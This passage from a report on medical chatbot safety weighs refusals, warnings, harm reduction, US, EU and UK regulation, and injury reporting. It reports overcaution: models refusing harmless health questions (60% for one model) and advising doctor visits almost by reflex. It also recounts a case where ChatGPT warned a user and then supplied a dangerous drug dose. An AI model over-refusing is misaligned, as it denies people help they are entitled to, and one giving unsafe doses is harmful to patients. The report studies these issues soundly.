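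These rates are high by design, because a question counted as hard only if at least 10 of the 30 models refused it. The average refusal rate on this set therefore could not be below 33%, and it was 42%. Some refusals may also have been reasonable, since up to three of the seven screening models could have objected to a question that stayed in the test. The results show that models refuse some harmless questions, but not how often they refuse ordinary patients. All the models in the table also have successors.

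A model that answers everything would have a refusal rate close to zero, so a low rate doesn't prove good judgement. Caution tends to reduce both unsafe answers and answers to harmless questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe responses to only 1.6% of the dangerous requests in the test by Li and colleagues, but it refused 60% of the harmless questions here. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research across many subjects that found a correlation of 0.88 between models' safety scores and their over-refusal rates.

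Zhang and colleagues describe a method from OpenAI that scores each answer for safety and helpfulness and multiplies them. An unsafe answer scores low even if it is helpful, and so does a bare refusal when a safe partial answer is possible. Models trained this way became more helpful, and safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes. This is the best evidence that developers can replace many refusals with partial answers, although it comes from tests, not patients.

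### What each safeguard changes

| Safeguard | Part of the harm formula it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Number of answers | Lost benefits and harm moved elsewhere |
| Safer partial answer | Unsafe share | Less detail for people with good reasons to ask |
| Asking for missing facts | Unsafe share | Some people give up before the end |
| Directing people to urgent care | Unsafe share and injury rate | Unnecessary emergency visits |
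| Warnings | Uptake | People stop noticing them |
| Protections for minors and people in crisis | Uptake and injury rate among those most at risk | Less privacy, and restrictions on adults mistaken for children |
| Defences against tampering | Unsafe share | Engineering work |
| Monitoring | How long a fault lasts | Less privacy |
| Incident reporting | None directly, but it helps to measure the injury rate | Administration |

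Asking for missing facts takes little effort and addresses a common fault. One more question about the swallowed penny could have revealed a button battery. But asking doesn't help when a chatbot fails to use facts the user has already supplied. Long questioning also drives people away, and almost half of those who started with Symptomate's chatbot gave up. One or two questions whose answers could change the advice are therefore better than a full medical history.

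Advice to seek urgent care would have helped the man with chest pain, but it becomes expensive if chatbots give it too readily. EMARKETER recommends that companies train models to give "overly cautious guidance" about symptoms, doses and emergencies. Suppose an extra 1% of American health conversations ended with advice to go to an emergency room. If 24% of those people went, the share of Symptomate's chatbot users who said they would, hospitals would have 480,000 more visits a month on top of about 13 million. Even if those visits prevented all 3,000 injuries in the middle estimate, most of them mild, preventing each injury would take 160 extra visits.

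More selective caution is possible in principle. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* that a tool for doctors leaned towards caution, whereas ChatGPT Health missed emergencies. But a patient at home has to decide whether to follow an unnecessary referral without a doctor to overrule it.

Warnings are already almost universal. For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues took 227 questions that patients had sent to online doctors about undiagnosed symptoms and put them to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 in July 2025. Of the 908 replies, 97% advised seeing a professional, at least if the symptoms continued. The advice was firmer in urgent cases.

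A doctor and a psychologist judged 34% of the questions suitable for self-care or a later appointment, but GPT-4o plainly told most of those patients to see a professional too. If almost every answer recommends a doctor, the recommendation doesn't help people tell a serious problem from a trivial one. Reis and colleagues counted warnings but did not test whether people heed them. In the Nelson case, ChatGPT warned Nelson and then gave a dose anyway, so a warning can't make up for an unsafe answer.

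Protections for people in crisis can be unreliable, as ChatGPT Health's inconsistent helpline banner showed. No published study seems to have measured whether such banners, or limits on what minors can ask, reduce injuries. There is still a good case for them under the decision rule, because showing a helpline barely inconveniences other users, and preventing a single suicide outweighs a great deal of small inconvenience. Stricter limits for minors need more care, since a teenager who can't ask an adult about contraception or a drug overdose may still need the answer.

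Defences against tampering are easier to justify than their record suggests, because they don't make the system less useful to people who ask ordinary questions. They may prevent little harm, since none of the recorded injuries described so far involved tampering. Testing an update before release also leaves the system just as useful for ordinary questions.

Monitoring mainly limits rare disasters. In the earlier example, a faulty update misstated a painkiller dose for 48 hours and injured 1,700 people. If monitoring helped the developer notice the fault within six hours, about 210 people would be injured, nearly 1,500 fewer. If such a fault has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring each month, monitoring would prevent about 15 injuries a month on average, which is only half a per cent of the everyday total.

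### The case for harm reduction

Harm reduction developed as a way to limit the damage from drug use. Needle exchanges, for example, give clean needles to people who inject drugs, which limits the spread of HIV without requiring anyone to stop. Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025) apply this idea to medical AI in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*. They argue that patients and clinicians will keep using chatbots whatever the rules, and that a ban would hide that use from institutions that could make it safer. They favor teaching people to use chatbots well, targeting the largest harms instead of making symbolic gestures, and accepting achievable improvements.

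They illustrate this with two hypothetical patients. One, newly diagnosed with diabetes, asks a chatbot to explain the terms and uses its answers to prepare questions for her next appointment. The other has heart failure and follows generic advice to drink more fluids, which puts him in hospital. Both ask reasonable questions, but he uses the answers in place of professional advice.

Moëll and Sand Aronsson also rate the risks to patients from 0 to 10, weighting frequency and severity equally. Misinformation scores 8 and breaches of privacy score 9. To support the privacy score, they cite the 133 million American health records breached in 2023, but most of those breaches came through cloud services and suppliers, so they are weak evidence about conversations with chatbots. The scores are meant only to set priorities, so an 8 is not twice as bad as a 4, and they can't replace estimates of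 injury in the decision rule.

The comparison with needle exchanges has limits. Researchers can count infections to see whether an exchange works, but nobody has shown that advising people to check a chatbot's answers prevents injuries. Checking is also hardest for people who can't easily see a doctor. A health service that hands out needles doesn't profit from drug use, but a chatbot company usually benefits when people use its product more.

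Nelson's case shows how harm reduction can go wrong. His family says GPT-4o had instructions to inform people without trying to change their minds, and a drug clinic might well give its staff the same instructions. But clinic staff could see that a client was intoxicated, would ask what he had taken, and would call an ambulance if he stopped responding.

### The case for stricter rules

Harm reduction takes widespread use as given. A critic can reply that companies made it widespread by releasing and promoting these products before anyone knew how many people they would injure. A drug manufacturer has to show that a new medicine is safe enough before selling it, whereas with general chatbots the burden of producing evidence falls mostly on the people who have been injured.

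Uncertainty is a better argument for caution when the injuries are irreversible. If the true number of injuries is near the top of the combined range, many people could die or be permanently disabled before researchers found out, whereas a developer can relax an over-cautious chatbot later. But refusals can also kill, for example when a person doesn't learn that a symptom needs an ambulance. Irreversibility therefore supports strictness mainly where a bad answer is more dangerous than no answer, as with schedules for stopping epilepsy medicine or doses for combining sedatives.

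The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), by two student authors at Harvard, argues that people who are poor or unfamiliar with chatbots are more likely to describe their symptoms in ways that produce errors, and that they have a financial reason to believe a reassuring answer. But people who use AI because they can't afford a doctor would also lose the most if chatbots stopped answering.

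Clinicians have to meet a standard of care, though they aren't expected to be right every time. For example, a doctor is expected to ask about other medicines before suggesting a sedative, and a licensing board can act if he doesn't. A reasonable equivalent for a chatbot would be to ask the questions a competent nurse would ask, and to stop giving personal advice when the answers show that the person needs to be examined.

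That standard fits some products better than others. A company that invites people to connect their medical records to a health service encourages them to rely on it, so it is fair to demand evidence of safety before launch. The same demand is harder to justify for every general chatbot that can explain a blood test. The argument for stricter safeguards supports testing, monitoring and limits on a few dangerous subjects much better than it supports refusing everyday questions.

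### American rules in December 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, but it has not treated general chatbots as devices. The legal definition depends on whether a product is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A Petrie-Flom Center article argues that OpenAI's disclaimer for ChatGPT Health doesn't settle whether the product is a device, because the FDA can also consider its design and how the company knows customers use it. Under this interpretation, a health chatbot without safeguards against self-diagnosis is a device regardless of its disclaimer, but the FDA has not adopted that view.

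In January 2026, the FDA updated two policies without public input and narrowed the range of products it oversees (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software*). One of the policies covers general wellness products. Congress had removed some wellness software from the definition of a device in 2016, but the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* notes that the regulatory status of newer products, such as wellness chatbots, had become unclear.

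The other policy covers software that supports clinical decisions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions that such software must meet to be exempt from regulation, including that its recommendations go to a health professional. Chatbots that advise patients directly can't meet that condition, but in practice they have gone unregulated. In Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the agency would not pursue products "simply providing information like ChatGPT or Google" over an inaccurate result.

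The FDA has since begun to consider a fuller policy. On 18 August, under a new acting commissioner, the agency announced a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices (FDA, 2026). FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is not draft guidance and does not change policy.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a proposed grid for judging risk. One axis runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. A general explanation of headaches would rank low on both, while a schedule for stopping epilepsy medicine would rank fairly high on the first and high on the second. The two axes roughly match uptake and severity in the harm formula. The grid leaves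 out how many people use a product, which also affects the total harm.

Covington points out that the paper doesn't settle which chatbots count as medical devices. The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitored it closely afterwards. That would suit chatbots, because the injury rate is the biggest unknown and tests before launch can't measure it, but the monitoring would have to record injuries.

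*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. The FDA's priorities for the year to September 2027 include draft guidance on generative AI, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Binding requirements could take much longer. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance only years later.

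Mental health has received more attention. An FDA advisory committee discussed AI devices for mental health in November 2025. *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025) describes members as shocked by some of the agency's questions.

States have acted faster, though mostly on narrow subjects. The Petrie-Flom Center counts more than 200 AI statutes in 48 states, mainly on transparency, consumer protection and child safety. Illinois has banned AI therapy without a licensed professional since August 2025. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and barred AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed clinician. Some of these laws may not last, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that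 the administration considers too burdensome.

Existing laws may also apply to chatbots. The plaintiff in the suit covered by CBS News alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by giving medical advice without a licence. If a court agreed, companies would face a much stricter rule than anything the FDA has proposed.

### Rules in the EU and the UK

In the EU and the UK, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. EU law defines that intent mainly by what the maker says in its labels, instructions and advertising, so a disclaimer carries more weight there than it might in the US. The UK's medicines regulator has likewise said that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims for it.

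Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. The Act's stricter requirements for AI in medical devices don't apply yet. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring in new liability rules that treat software as a product. These will let people claim compensation for injuries from defective software that goes on sale after that date, including for medically recognised psychological harm. The UK has no comparable general law on AI.

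### Company terms and ECRI's warning

OpenAI's terms prohibit medical uses that its product allows. Law360 reported in November 2025 that the company's updated policy prohibits using its products for medical advice that requires a professional licence. EMARKETER reports that OpenAI, responding to the Winters suit, told *The New York Times* that its terms rule out using ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment. Yet hundreds of millions of people ask it about health, and OpenAI has built a service for them. A term that most users never read and the product doesn't enforce prevents almost no harm, though it may help the company in court.

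ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* gives an example in which a chatbot wrongly approved placing an electrode for electrical surgery over a patient's shoulder blade, which could have caused burns. Such an error endangers patients whose doctors or nurses consult chatbots. The list is written mainly for healthcare organisations.

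The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026* explains that ECRI ranks hazards by urgency, not by how often or how badly they injure people. The top ranking therefore doesn't mean that chatbots injure more people than the other hazards, which include falsified medicines and misconnected tubes. ECRI tested only general chatbots and left out ChatGPT Health. Its moderate recommendations are that users learn the tools' limits and check important answers with someone knowledgeable, and that hospitals train staff and audit their AI systems.

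### Who has to report an injury?

Manufacturers of medicines and medical devices must report serious injuries to regulators in the US, the UK and many other countries. Reiter points out that chatbots have no comparable requirement. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general models to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. That duty applies only if the developer learns of the injury and links it to the model. California's law on advanced AI also requires some incident reports, but an ordinary injury from a medical answer would fall well below its threshold for catastrophic harm.

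Voluntary reporting is growing. ECRI (2026) expanded its reporting network in August to collect and investigate AI errors in patient care. In November its chief executive said it would work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform after hospitals start using them (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI*, 2026). Both schemes are poorly placed to detect cases in which someone stayed at home because of a chatbot's answer.

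Reiter proposes that governments require companies to report safety problems and make it easy for users to report them too. Feedback and usage data now go to the companies, which treat them as commercial secrets. Reporting alone would not prevent injuries, and a company has no way of knowing that a user had a heart attack after closing the conversation. The number of reports would also be of little use for estimating the injury rate unless companies disclosed how many health conversations they handle.

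Even so, mandatory reporting does well under the decision rule, because it doesn't take answers away from anyone and could help narrow the largest uncertainty in the estimate. Companies would not always have to wait for complaints. OpenAI, for example, could search its logs for messages in which users come back and describe what happened, like the one from Nelson's friend about the Xanax, and report how many it finds.
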